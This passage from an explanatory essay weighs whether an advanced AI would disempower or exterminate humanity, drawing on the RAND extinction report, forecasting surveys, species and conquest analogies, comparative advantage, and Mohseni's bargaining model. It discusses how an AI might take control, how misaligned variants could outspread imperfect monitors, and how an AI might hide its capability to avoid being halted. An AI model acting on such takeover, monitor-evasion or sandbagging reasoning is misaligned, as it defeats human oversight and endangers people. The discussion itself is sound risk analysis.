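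Disarming people could still kill many of them, because taking away the electricity and computers that an AI's rivals would need might also stop the pumps, hospitals and supply chains that cities depend on. But the AI would not need the survivors to die. Under the obstacle argument, an AI therefore has a strong reason to disempower humanity and a much weaker one to make it extinct.

### The RAND study

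Even an AI that wanted everyone dead might fail. RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes working on it with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

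"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a 2025 RAND report, examines nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. It finds no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive, and they might be able to rebuild the population.

The team could not rule out extinction by pathogens. Vermeer points out that a disease killing 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

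The third threat came closest to refuting the hypothesis. An actor could in principle heat the Earth until no part of it was habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat", although its authors were unsure what AI would contribute. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not impossible.

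The team concluded that in all three cases an AI would need four things to succeed: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

According to The Sociable's account, the RAND report says that heating on this scale could not be unintentional because the actor would have to hide it from human observers. That is a good argument while people can discover the project and stop it. But an AI that had already taken control would not need to hide the heating, and it could overheat the planet merely by running too many machines. The argument against accidental extinction is therefore much weaker after a takeover than before one.

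The Existential Risk Observatory objects more broadly that a far more intelligent system need not limit itself to three threats that humans already know about. This is true, but it is hard to know how much weight to give methods that nobody can describe, and a commenter on the Observatory's article reasonably asks for a concrete example. The point about control is better because it doesn't depend on unknown technology.

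### Forecasters and remote populations

Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were also sceptical. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, estimated various risks and tried to change each other's minds. The sceptics argued that it would be extremely difficult for an AI to kill everyone, since some people live in places so remote that a disaster elsewhere might never reach them.

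Their estimates of the risks by 2100 were as follows. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000, so some people could survive an "extinction".

| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

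Dividing each group's median probability of extinction from AI by its median probability of an AI catastrophe is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters expected roughly one in six AI catastrophes to lead to extinction, and experts roughly one in four. Both groups apparently expected many people to survive most such catastrophes.

These figures are now dated, and both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. On average, the superforecasters had put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the experts at 8.6 per cent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. This error is a reason to distrust their estimates of when a dangerous AI might exist, but it has little bearing on how hard it would be to reach a remote island.

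In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median was also 5 per cent when the question specified the next hundred years. Both medians are higher than the tournament's figures for extinction, but the survey questions also covered disempowerment.

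The same problem affects p(doom), the usual shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include lesser outcomes, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The estimates are best read as informed opinion, and the argument about remote populations has to be judged on its own merits.

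### What happens after the first disaster

Sienicki and Sienicki add that people's circumstances differ and that some may be able to adapt even after severe disruption. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

The reply is that an AI would still be there after the first disaster. A plague dies out when it runs out of people to infect, and a war ends, so the survivors may have centuries to recover. An AI that had taken control could keep building, and the survivors would have to live on a planet it was still changing. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that extinction could then follow by any means and over any timespan.

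The chance that anyone survives depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose that a disaster leaves 100 isolated communities, each with a 1 per cent chance of dying out every year. If the danger passes after ten years, about 90 will be left. If it continues, the expected number falls to about 37 after a century, and after 500 years there is a 52 per cent chance that none remain. After 1,000 years that chance is over 99 per cent.

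The calculation assumes that the communities die out independently and never found new ones. New settlements would improve humanity's chances, but anything that affected every community at once, such as waste heat or loss of sunlight, would worsen them, and islands would be no safer than cities.

The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger for sudden routes, in which an AI tries to kill everyone in a single attack. Some people would probably escape, and the AI would need a further reason to go after them. In a 2023 Noema article, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also objected that AI cannot physically hunt people. Better robots could change that, but the AI would still have to find the survivors.

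The reply is stronger for slow routes. An AI that kept expanding across the Earth could kill the last survivors without looking for them, much as farming harmed thylacines that no bounty hunter found. The AI would have to last a long time, have goals that favored continued expansion, and not accept even a small loss to those goals to keep part of the planet habitable. If those conditions held, survivors being scattered across the world would only delay extinction.

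Slow extinction could also take longer than most forecasts allow for. If an AI took control in 2090 and the last people died in 2300, forecasters who had ruled out extinction by 2100 would have been right.

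## How far the comparison with other species holds

People wanted the thylacine's land and the great auk's meat, and both species went extinct. Some writers draw the broader lesson that people would depend on an advanced AI as other animals now depend on people. Stuart Russell called this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

### The gorilla argument

In its simplest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

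1. Humans control the fate of other animals because they have superior cognitive abilities.
2. AI will have cognitive abilities superior to those of humans.
3. Therefore AI will control the fate of humans.

A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but Bostrom (2014) argues in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, asks how we can keep power forever over entities far more powerful than we are. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever anyone else wants or does.

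The conclusion follows only if the abilities that gave humans power over gorillas would also give an AI power over humans. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who likes the argument as a short introduction to AI risk but calls it "very far from airtight logic". The page also lists several objections, including that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense, and that a calculator is better at sums than any person but has no power.

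Another objection is that human dominance comes from culture, the knowledge and tools people pass on, rather than from individual intelligence. People 100,000 years ago had brains much like ours, yet the survival of gorillas did not depend on them. AI Impacts also gives a version of the argument that attributes human dominance to coordination as well as cognition. Neither point is very reassuring about a large population of AIs that work together, since Russell expects every copy of a general-purpose AI to have access to all human knowledge and skills. But culture also includes mines, power stations and chip factories, which an AI can't copy and which people would own at the start.

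Vinding (2018) objects in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that people use "intelligence" both for cognitive abilities and for the ability to achieve goals in general. If it means the ability to achieve goals, the premise that intelligence gives humans power over other animals is true almost by definition, but an AI's high scores on reasoning tests don't show that it has this ability. If it means abilities such as memory and reasoning, AI may well surpass us, but it is unclear how much of our power over gorillas those abilities explain. Defining advanced AI by the tasks that matter for gaining power avoids the ambiguity but assumes much of what the gorilla argument was meant to prove.

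Even a sound version of the comparison would establish only that AI would control what happens to people. People have that control over gorillas, which still survive. The Jane Goodall Institute's *Lost in the Mist* reported in 2016 that eastern gorillas had declined by 70 per cent in 20 years, and listed hunting around mines and the loss of forest among the causes. Mountain gorillas, which belong to the same species, grew from around 600 in the late 1980s to just over 1,000 by 2018, because rangers guarded them and tourists paid to see them. In both cases, the outcome depended on what people wanted.

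### What happened to the other species

Most species have survived us so far. The 164 bird species that have died out since 1500 are about 1.5 per cent of the total. Large animals have done much worse. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses an estimate that half of all megafauna species died out soon after people arrived, between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. The climate was also changing for part of that time, and researchers still disagree about how much of the loss hunters caused. He also projects, from the present status of living mammals, that about 16 per cent of mammal species could die out within a century.

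Some animals benefit from living near people. Rats and pigeons feed on what we grow and throw away. American farmers and government hunters shot, trapped and poisoned coyotes as well as wolves, but coyotes spread and now live in every state except Hawaii.

People also spend money and effort on saving species that are of little practical use to them. By 1987 only 27 California condors were left, partly because the birds ate carcasses containing lead from hunters' bullets. Biologists caught the last wild ones and bred them in captivity, and there are now more than 500. The condor's recovery shows that a more capable species doesn't always wipe out a less capable one. But it does little to weaken the extinction argument, because people rescued the condor out of concern for it, and the AI in premise 1 has no such concern. Conservation also came too late for Steller's sea cow, and the animals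 it saves usually live where people allow them to.

### Which traits help a species survive

Small animals tend to survive better than large ones, mainly because they breed faster and need less land. A rat population can recover within about a year from a campaign that kills nine in ten. A human population growing at 4 per cent a year, about the fastest that any has sustained, would need

ln 10 / ln 1.04 ≈ 59 years

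to recover from the same loss. Humans are large animals by this standard. Researchers often count any animal over about 44 kilograms as megafauna, and the average adult weighs more than that.

Our range and numbers strongly favour our survival. No large wild animal has ever had a population of eight billion or lived on every continent, and few can eat as many different foods as we can. But most people depend on farms and trade. Before farming, the world probably supported no more than several million people, which is still far more than the species would need to survive.

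Usefulness is a less reliable protection. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimate that livestock outweigh all wild mammals about fourteen to one, but the great auk died out because it was useful to people. Animals benefit from being useful when somebody owns them and wants more of them next year. Even then, the wild form may disappear, as the aurochs did in 1627 while its domestic descendants, cattle, multiplied.

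These traits would matter less if an AI changed the whole planet. Rats and coyotes thrive near people because cities and farms supply food and shelter, but a landscape of solar panels and data centres might not supply people with either.

### Freitas-Groff's estimates

In 2023 Freitas-Groff tried to quantify comparisons of this kind. He chose six reference classes, which are sets of past events to which the arrival of a superhuman AI might belong, and looked at how often the events in each ended badly. For each class he estimated the chance of human extinction, the share of resources that AI would control, or both. The table gives his weighted averages for the first 50 years after such an AI appears.

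| What AI is compared with | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | – |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Other threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |

The control figures measure different things. Those for governments and companies are based on shares of spending, employment and assets, while the one for inventions is an estimate of the chance that a major invention transforms the world.

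The extinction figure for inventions involves a simple calculation. Suppose that n earlier inventions looked capable of ending humanity and none did. If we start with a standard prior that treats a high and a low risk evenly (a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5), the estimate for the next such invention is

1 / (2n + 2)

Freitas-Groff counted ten categories of threatening invention, which gives a probability of 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent, over ten years. Most of that figure comes from the prior. Nobody could have observed an earlier human extinction, so the lack of one on record is weaker evidence than it looks. He suggests treating the result as an upper bound.

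Across all the classes, his estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03 and 4 per cent depending on how he combines them. His estimates of the chance that AI controls the resources people now have run from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages between 16 and 26 per cent. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and offers it as a starting point for further argument.

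The figure for control is so much higher than the one for extinction partly because of how he measured them. An AI that ran 30 per cent of the economy would count as 30 per cent control, whereas extinction counts only if everyone dies. Control as he defines it could even be good for people. He also used different comparisons for the two figures. Governments, which already handle a large share of the world's resources, raise the control figure and are not used in the extinction figure. Asteroids and exploding stars, which very rarely threaten anyone, lower only the extinction figure.

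This gap nearly disappears in the comparison with other species, where the averages for extinction and loss of control are 6.7 and 6.0 per cent. These figures therefore give someone who relies mainly on the animal record no reason to think extinction much less likely than loss of control. Freitas-Groff notes that the more we rely on humanity's effect on animals, the more worried we should be.

The species figure depends heavily on which species count as newcomers. If humans are the only relevant one, the chance that a megafauna species dies out is 50 per cent. But Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by other great apes, so he also divides by the eight living great ape species, which gives 6.25 per cent, and by about 450 primate species, which gives 0.11 per cent. Dividing is reasonable only if the other primates count as comparable cases in which a newcomer could have caused extinctions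 but didn't. He quotes Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. That might mean that intelligence seldom brings control, or that control requires something only humans have reached. In the second case, the 50 per cent figure should not be divided, because an advanced AI would by definition also have reached whatever control requires.

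### Mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference

Creatures with conflicting goals rarely exterminate one another, which suggests a more optimistic comparison with AI. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and catch more rodents near the herd. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. If mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference are the usual outcomes, the argument goes, we should expect one of them with AI as well. Greater ability would not change this, because it makes it easier to avoid people or cooperate with them as well as to kill them.

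The examples include only species that coexist today, so they leave out relationships that ended in extinction, such as the one between people and the great auk. Many of the pairs also have little to compete for. People can't live in the open sea where plankton drift, and counting thousands of marine species that we never encounter makes peaceful outcomes look more typical than they are when two species need the same land.

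The share of species that died out can vary greatly depending on which species are counted. The four forest birds that died out in eastern North America were about 2 per cent of the forest bird species there, but at least 14 per cent of those that lived nowhere else. Humans live only on Earth, so if an AI's industry covered the planet, humans would be like the birds that lived nowhere else.

Indifference should not be counted as a safe outcome, because it describes an attitude rather than a result. Someone clearing a rainforest may be as indifferent to its insects as a swimmer is to plankton, but the clearing kills the insects, while the swimmer does little harm. A capable AI could find ways to pursue its goals without harming people that we would not find ourselves, but avoiding harm becomes harder as the stronger party expands. A farmer can plough round a nest when there is other land to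 use, but not when the aim is to farm every field in the valley.

Only one part of the optimistic argument holds up, its claim that a conflict of interest is not enough to predict extermination. This makes premise 2 harder to defend, since it requires that using what people live on, or removing them, serves the AI better than any arrangement that leaves them alone.

### Conquest among humans

The gap in ability between humans and other animals is enormous, but conquests among humans show what a small gap can do. Kokotajlo (2020) collected three examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. According to Macmillan's history textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, the emperor Atahualpa had some forty thousand men nearby and felt he had little to fear. The Spaniards ambushed and captured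 him, then collected a huge ransom in gold. In 1533 they executed him and took the capital, Cuzco.

Pizarro's men were no more intelligent than the Incas. They had horses, steel and guns, and they arrived when the empire was divided, which let them recruit local allies. Hernán Cortés relied on allies even more heavily, with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors in his final assault on the Aztec capital. Smallpox had also killed many people on every side.

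These conquests are fair evidence that a small group can take control of a large society if it can turn people there against one another. They also suggest that an AI might need human helpers to take control. Kokotajlo notes that he is not a historian and that the cases do not prove anything about AI.

The conquest of Peru is much weaker evidence for extinction. The native population of the Andes fell by well over half in the following century, mostly from disease, but the Spanish wanted the survivors as workers. From the 1570s the colonial government drafted some 13,000 men a year for the silver mines at Potosí, where many died. Millions of people still speak Quechua, the main language of the Inca empire.

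In Tasmania the settlers wanted pasture and had little use for Aboriginal labour. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there in 1803, and by the mid-1830s the authorities had moved about two hundred survivors, nearly all who were left, to a smaller island. Their descendants live in Tasmania today. The two colonies differed in many other ways, so the contrast fits the explanation that demand for labour saves a conquered people but doesn't prove it. An AI that could replace human workers would be closer to the Tasmanian settlers than to Pizarro in its need for human labour.

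### What gorillas could not do, and what an AI may not need

People build and train AI systems, whereas gorillas had no part in designing the human mind. The publisher's summary of Bostrom's book calls this our one advantage: "we get to make the first move". If training reliably made an AI care about people, we might do very well even if it controlled our fate. The closest precedent in nature is domestication, in which people turned wolves into dogs that mostly want to please them. But in that case the more capable species did the shaping, and there is no known case of a less capable species deliberately shaping the goals of a more capable one.

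Conitzer imagines such a case in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He concedes that the analogy is "very much broken" as an account of how AI arises, because AI is our own creation, and uses it only to ask what success would look like. In one of his stories, ants have given humans a goal that rewards killing anteaters. The humans breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside ant colonies in order to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, since they have no concept of a farm. In another story, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they can't use a fungicide when disease strikes the colonies. Designing the AI gives humans an advantage that gorillas lacked, but its value depends on the designers knowing what to ask for.

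Other differences make our position worse than the gorilla's. People need breathable air, fresh water, farmland and a tolerable temperature, so even careless people have a reason to keep the planet fit for animals. Machines can run without oxygen or crops and in a much wider range of temperatures. An AI that no longer depended on people might therefore have no use for a living planet, and it would then lack the limit that our biology places on the damage we do to other species.

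AI is also arriving quickly. Africa lost far fewer of its large mammals than Australia or the Americas did. A common explanation is that African animals evolved alongside human hunters and learned to fear them, while animals elsewhere met skilled hunters suddenly. If that is right, a slow increase in AI abilities would be safer for people than a sudden one, because laws and defences would have time to develop.

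### Possibility, mechanism and probability

Humans have driven other species extinct without hating them. Even one such case is enough to show that indifference combined with greater ability can cause extinction.

An analogy can also suggest a mechanism, but only where the same causes apply. Habitat loss is a good comparison because people have physical needs, just as birds do. Overhunting is a poor one, since an AI would gain almost nothing from human bodies. The conquests suggest how a small force could gain control early on by exploiting divisions among people, but they provide little evidence about what an AI would do afterwards.

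The animal record is a poor source of probabilities. Half of the megafauna went extinct, and one newcomer, our own species, had a hand in most of those extinctions. They are therefore closer to one observation than to a hundred when estimating how often a far more capable newcomer destroys the species it meets. Freitas-Groff's figures for megafauna also differ by a factor of 450 depending on whether he counts humans alone or every primate. More data on extinct animals would not help him choose between them, because the choice depends on facts about AI, above all what it would want and whether it could keep running without us.

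## Whether an advanced AI would still need humans

An AI that could not keep running without people would have a strong reason to keep them alive, even if it did not care about their welfare. People mine the ores, make the chips, run the power stations and repair the cables that every current AI system depends on. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would probably lose its electricity within weeks. Some writers hope this dependence will last, so that humans and AI keep benefiting from each other however capable AI becomes.

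*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) collects several versions of the hope that an advanced AI would still need humans. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson writes that when AI complements human work, people "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks people have a lasting advantage over machines because they care about other people. The boldest version, which relies on comparative advantage, is meant to hold even if an AI does every job better than any person.

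### Comparative advantage

A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less than others do by spending her time on it. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 20 programs or 10 letters, while Ann can write 1 program or 5 letters. The AI is faster at both, but it gives up two programs for each letter it writes, while Ann gives up only a fifth of a program.

Suppose also that the AI and Ann each work ten hours a day, and that the AI needs 50 letters and as many programs as possible. If it works alone, it spends five hours on the letters and writes 100 programs in the other five. If Ann spends her day on the letters, the AI writes 200 programs. Her work is therefore worth 100 programs to the AI, although she could have written only 10 herself. Any payment between 10 and 100 programs leaves both better off.

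In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day beat people at everything. He argues that people could still have work because computing power will always be finite, so somebody has to decide what to use it for. In the version he reposted on his blog Noahpinion in 2026, a unit of computing produces $1,000 of value by doing an hour's work as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200. The best arrangement is for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, for a total of $2,200.

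Some readers objected that computing will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that more AI makes a society richer, and a richer society has more valuable things for AI to do, so using it on a lesser task will always mean giving up more valuable work. People might also be rich enough by then to pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment without hesitation.

He grants one exception. His argument needs a limit that applies to AI but not to humans, and energy limits both. If more energy were all it took to make more computing, he writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". Suppose the land and energy that keep Ann alive could run a second AI. The two AIs would spend five hours a day on letters and 15 on programs, and would write 300 programs. With Ann and one AI, the total was 200 before she was paid anything. She still has a comparative advantage in letters, but the resources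 she lives on are worth more than her work. Yudkowsky likewise objects in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour goes on existing.

Smith doubts that the exception will apply soon. He argues that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be holding computing back. This is a good argument about the near future, but it is weaker for an advanced AI, which could presumably learn to build chip factories more cheaply than people can. Smith also expects governments to stop AI from taking too much energy, and in the repost he recommends laws to limit how much land and energy data centres use, but this assumes that people still make the laws.

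### Ants, horses and cows

A common argument against expecting AI to trade with us is that "we don't trade with ants". Grace (2023), in a post for AI Impacts, replies that ants could do plenty of work we would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing away other insects or carrying glue into cracks. By her estimate, a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of food a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, less than a human cleaner charges. She thinks we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or promise to pay them. Humans and AI can talk to each other, so they wouldn't have this problem.

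Grace points out that even ants with no skills could bargain with us if they understood us. They could leave the house in return for a plate of honey, which would save the owner the trouble of killing them. She also concedes that the comparison is too favorable to us in one respect, because ants can do things that we can't, while a time may come when people can do nothing that AI can't.

Being able to talk makes it possible for people and an AI to bargain, but the AI would have reason to hire people only if their work were cheaper than the alternatives. Someone who owned a tiny robot that cleaned the floor for a dollar would not pay ants five dollars to do it. Offering ants honey to move away works only if they have somewhere else to live, and people would have nowhere to go if an AI wanted the whole planet.

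According to Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012), owners sold many draft horses for meat and several breeds declined steeply as cheaper tractors replaced them, especially after the First World War in the United States and after the Second in Europe. The United States lost most of its horses and mules, even though they were still better at pulling things than at anything else. According to Smith, the main problem was that stables took up urban land and horses took up people's time, both of which had become more valuable for other purposes. Food mattered less because it was getting cheaper.

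*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) argues against comparing human workers to the horses that engines replaced. It quotes the main differences in its discussion of an earlier post, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. Engines could replace horses almost perfectly, whereas AI and people do not have quite the same abilities. People, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive. People also own the AIs, and will spend some of the profits on things other people make.

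The point about ownership is the strongest while people are in charge, but it doesn't help against an AI that has escaped their control. The other differences would protect people only if their work, with the best tools available, was worth more than the resources they lived on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no law of economics guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or wages above any particular level. Comparative advantage applies to everyone, yet about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today.

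An AI that needed humans might keep only as many as it had a use for, in whatever conditions used the fewest resources, until it found a substitute. Humans treat livestock in a similar way. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that cattle farmers decide which animals mate, and that breeders have produced chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk. Several companies are now trying to make beef without cows. If they succeed, there will be far fewer cows, because few people would keep them as pets.

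### A model of mutual need

Mohseni turns the question into a bargaining model. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, the AI gets the rest, and the human payoff is

u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s measures how much people can do with a given amount of resources. Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. This is the pre-AI baseline. AI makes people more productive, which raises s. If s = 5, humans need a share of only 0.2 to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

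The AI has its own goal, and its capability, κ, is how much it achieves per unit of resources. It works at full productivity only if humans get enough to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the full amount. This fraction is the AI's independence. At θ = 0 it can achieve nothing without people, and at θ = 1 they add nothing. Its alignment, α, is the weight it gives to the human payoff:

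u_A = (1 − α) × goal output + α × u_H

An AI with α = 0 pays people only for what they contribute. Without them it would produce κθ, and with them it produces κ(1 − x), so it gains from working with them only when

κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ

The AI's capability cancels out, so it does not affect this result. If humans need a share of 0.2 to be as well off as before AI, and sustaining their work requires no more than that, exchange can leave them better off only when θ is below 0.8. At θ = 0.7, the AI would give up to 0.3, so a deal that benefits humans is possible. At θ = 0.9, it would give at most 0.1, and humans would be worse off than before AI.

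Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. The terms they can insist on depend on their disagreement point, which is what they would have without a bargain. That can be well below the pre-AI baseline, because the AI may use up or take things people already had. Mohseni calls the fraction of the baseline they would lose δ. If δ = 0.5, humans would have a payoff of about 0.32 without a bargain, so they would be better off accepting any share above 0.076. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer only slightly more than that share, as long as it was enough to keep them working. Both sides would prefer this peaceful agreement to none, but it would leave humans with about half of what they had before AI.

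Competition can raise or lower the human share. If several AIs want to work with the same people, they bid the share up, but never above 1 − θ. Groups of people who can supply the same AI with what it needs undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. In one of Mohseni's calculations, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls the chips and other inputs that the AI depends on. This elite stays above its baseline without alignment until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an α of 0.81 to stay above their baseline even when θ is 0.5, although that gap comes from the assumptions that they have less bargaining power and more to lose.

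When θ = 1, an AI that does not care about humans loses by leaving them anything, unless they can still do it serious damage. Otherwise they depend on its alignment. To stay above the baseline b, humans need a share greater than x_h, and α must be at least

κx_h / (κx_h + b)

With x_h = 0.2 and b = 0.63, this is 2 / 2.63, or about 0.76, when κ = 10, and 20 / 20.63, or about 0.97, when κ = 100. A more capable AI therefore gives up more of its own goal by leaving people the same fifth of the resources.

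### Assumptions behind the model

These values of α depend on the units for the two payoffs, so 0.97 does not measure how kind an AI would have to be. Mohseni claims that the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever the units. This claim also assumes that the AI's goal is insatiable and that extra resources become ever more valuable to it compared with their value to people. If AI raised human productivity just as fast, with s going from 5 to 50 as κ went from 10 to 100, people would need only 2 per cent of the resources and the minimum α would stay at 0.76. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point.

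In the model, exchange stops protecting human living standards once θ is high enough, but there is no proof that θ will get that high. Mohseni assumes that as an AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent, gains bargaining power and could do more harm to people, while any harm they could do to it shrinks relative to its output. Robots that could build and maintain the whole supply chain for computing would make AI independent. But if new tasks for humans keep appearing, the AI's dependence on people may not end.

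Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the numbers to see how much the results depended on them. A deal that left both sides better off existed in 62 per cent of cases, but humans without an aligned AI got one in only 37 per cent because of the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

The model gives more reason to expect people to survive than to prosper. If a share of 0.05 is enough to keep people working, then until θ reached 0.95, an AI with α = 0 would do better to give them that share than to manage without them. It would therefore have a reason to keep some people alive well after θ passed 0.8 and exchange had stopped keeping them above the baseline. The AI would also need to be able to do without people for as long as it planned to exist. With full warehouses and new power stations, it might manage for a year, but an AI that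 plans centuries ahead would want to be sure that its robots could replace every part of themselves. This is a good reason to expect that an AI able to plan well would not kill everyone early on.

### Selection among AI variants

AI systems come in many versions, and those that spread most may not be the ones that care most about people. Mohseni considers a population in which each version grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned version leaves humans a share x_a, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing but risks a sanction. If monitors catch it with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources, misaligned versions spread when

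σq < x_a

Suppose that aligned AIs leave 20 per cent of their resources to humans and that a misaligned AI loses half its resources when caught. If monitors catch 30 per cent of misaligned AIs, the misaligned AIs keep 85 per cent of their resources on average, while aligned ones keep 80 per cent, so misaligned AIs gradually take over. Monitors would have to catch more than 40 per cent of them to prevent this.

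The danger is greater if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because each misaligned version that spreads also replaces an honest monitor. If monitors would catch 80 per cent of misaligned AIs when all the monitors were aligned, the tipping point is

1 − 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5

Misaligned versions die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above it.

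Developers now decide which versions of an AI to copy and which to retire, and customers can abandon a product that harms them. Mohseni counts both as sanctions, and says that such guided selection is closer to domestication than to natural selection. This selection works only if people can tell which versions are misaligned. He also shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI may gain by appearing less capable, whether or not it is aligned. The result about takeover assumes that AIs which keep more resources spread faster. That is plausible for AIs that own property or run their own businesses, but much less so for products that people buy because they are helpful.

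### Being outbid

People an AI had no use for could in principle carry on without it. They could grow food, cut hair and teach children for one another, and be no poorer than they were before AI. But they would need land, water and energy, and others might outbid them for these.

The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels averaging 37 watts per square metre would produce about 650,000 kilowatt-hours a year on that area. At 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would be worth about $32,000 before the cost of the panels, far more than most people in the world live on in a year. Farmland is affordable today because nobody wants to buy all the extra electricity that panels on it could produce. An AI that could turn every extra kilowatt-hour into more of what it valued would have reason to buy it. Food prices would then rise as panels replaced farms, and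 people could starve without anyone attacking them or breaking a law.

Something similar has happened before. Smith notes that growing crops for sale elsewhere probably worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late nineteenth century. He adds that large farms take most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In both cases, distant buyers could pay more than local people but bore them no hostility.

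Outbidding harms people who have to buy what they need. A farmer who owns her land can refuse to sell it and eat what she grows, while a neighbour who sells might become very rich. The economist Robin Hanson, whose view Mohseni discusses, hopes that people could live on income from what they own, under laws that both humans and AIs accept. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce those laws after people have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on whether that AI cares about people. If the laws are built into the AI as constraints, they are a form of alignment.

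### Institutions that no longer need people

Governments could prevent mass starvation by taxing the owners of AI or reserving land and energy for people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and co-authors, gives a reason to doubt they would. According to Mohseni, the paper argues that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that automation ends that reliance. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate, and a company has to keep its workers from going on strike. If AI did all this work, the people in charge could safely ignore everyone else. This could happen without a coup or any AI disobeying orders.

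As a partial precedent, Mohseni mentions research on oil, which finds that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions that people build while they still have influence may therefore outlast the state's need for its citizens. But Norway's government still relies on Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army, while a fully automated state would not need people for this work.

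### From poverty to extinction

Rulers who can ignore their citizens often leave them poor but seldom exterminate them. For poverty or disempowerment to lead to extinction, even subsistence farmers and landowners would have to lose their livelihoods, either because the law stopped protecting them or because damage such as waste heat reached them wherever they lived. There would also have to be no government, rich owner of AI, or AI that cared a little about people that was able and willing to help. Industrial expansion would have to continue until it had taken or ruined even the poorest land, where people might otherwise live for centuries because nobody else wanted it.

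The horse comparison is misleading here. Horse numbers fell in large part because owners stopped breeding them. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and many poor populations have grown quickly. Horses have also survived, because some people enjoy riding them.

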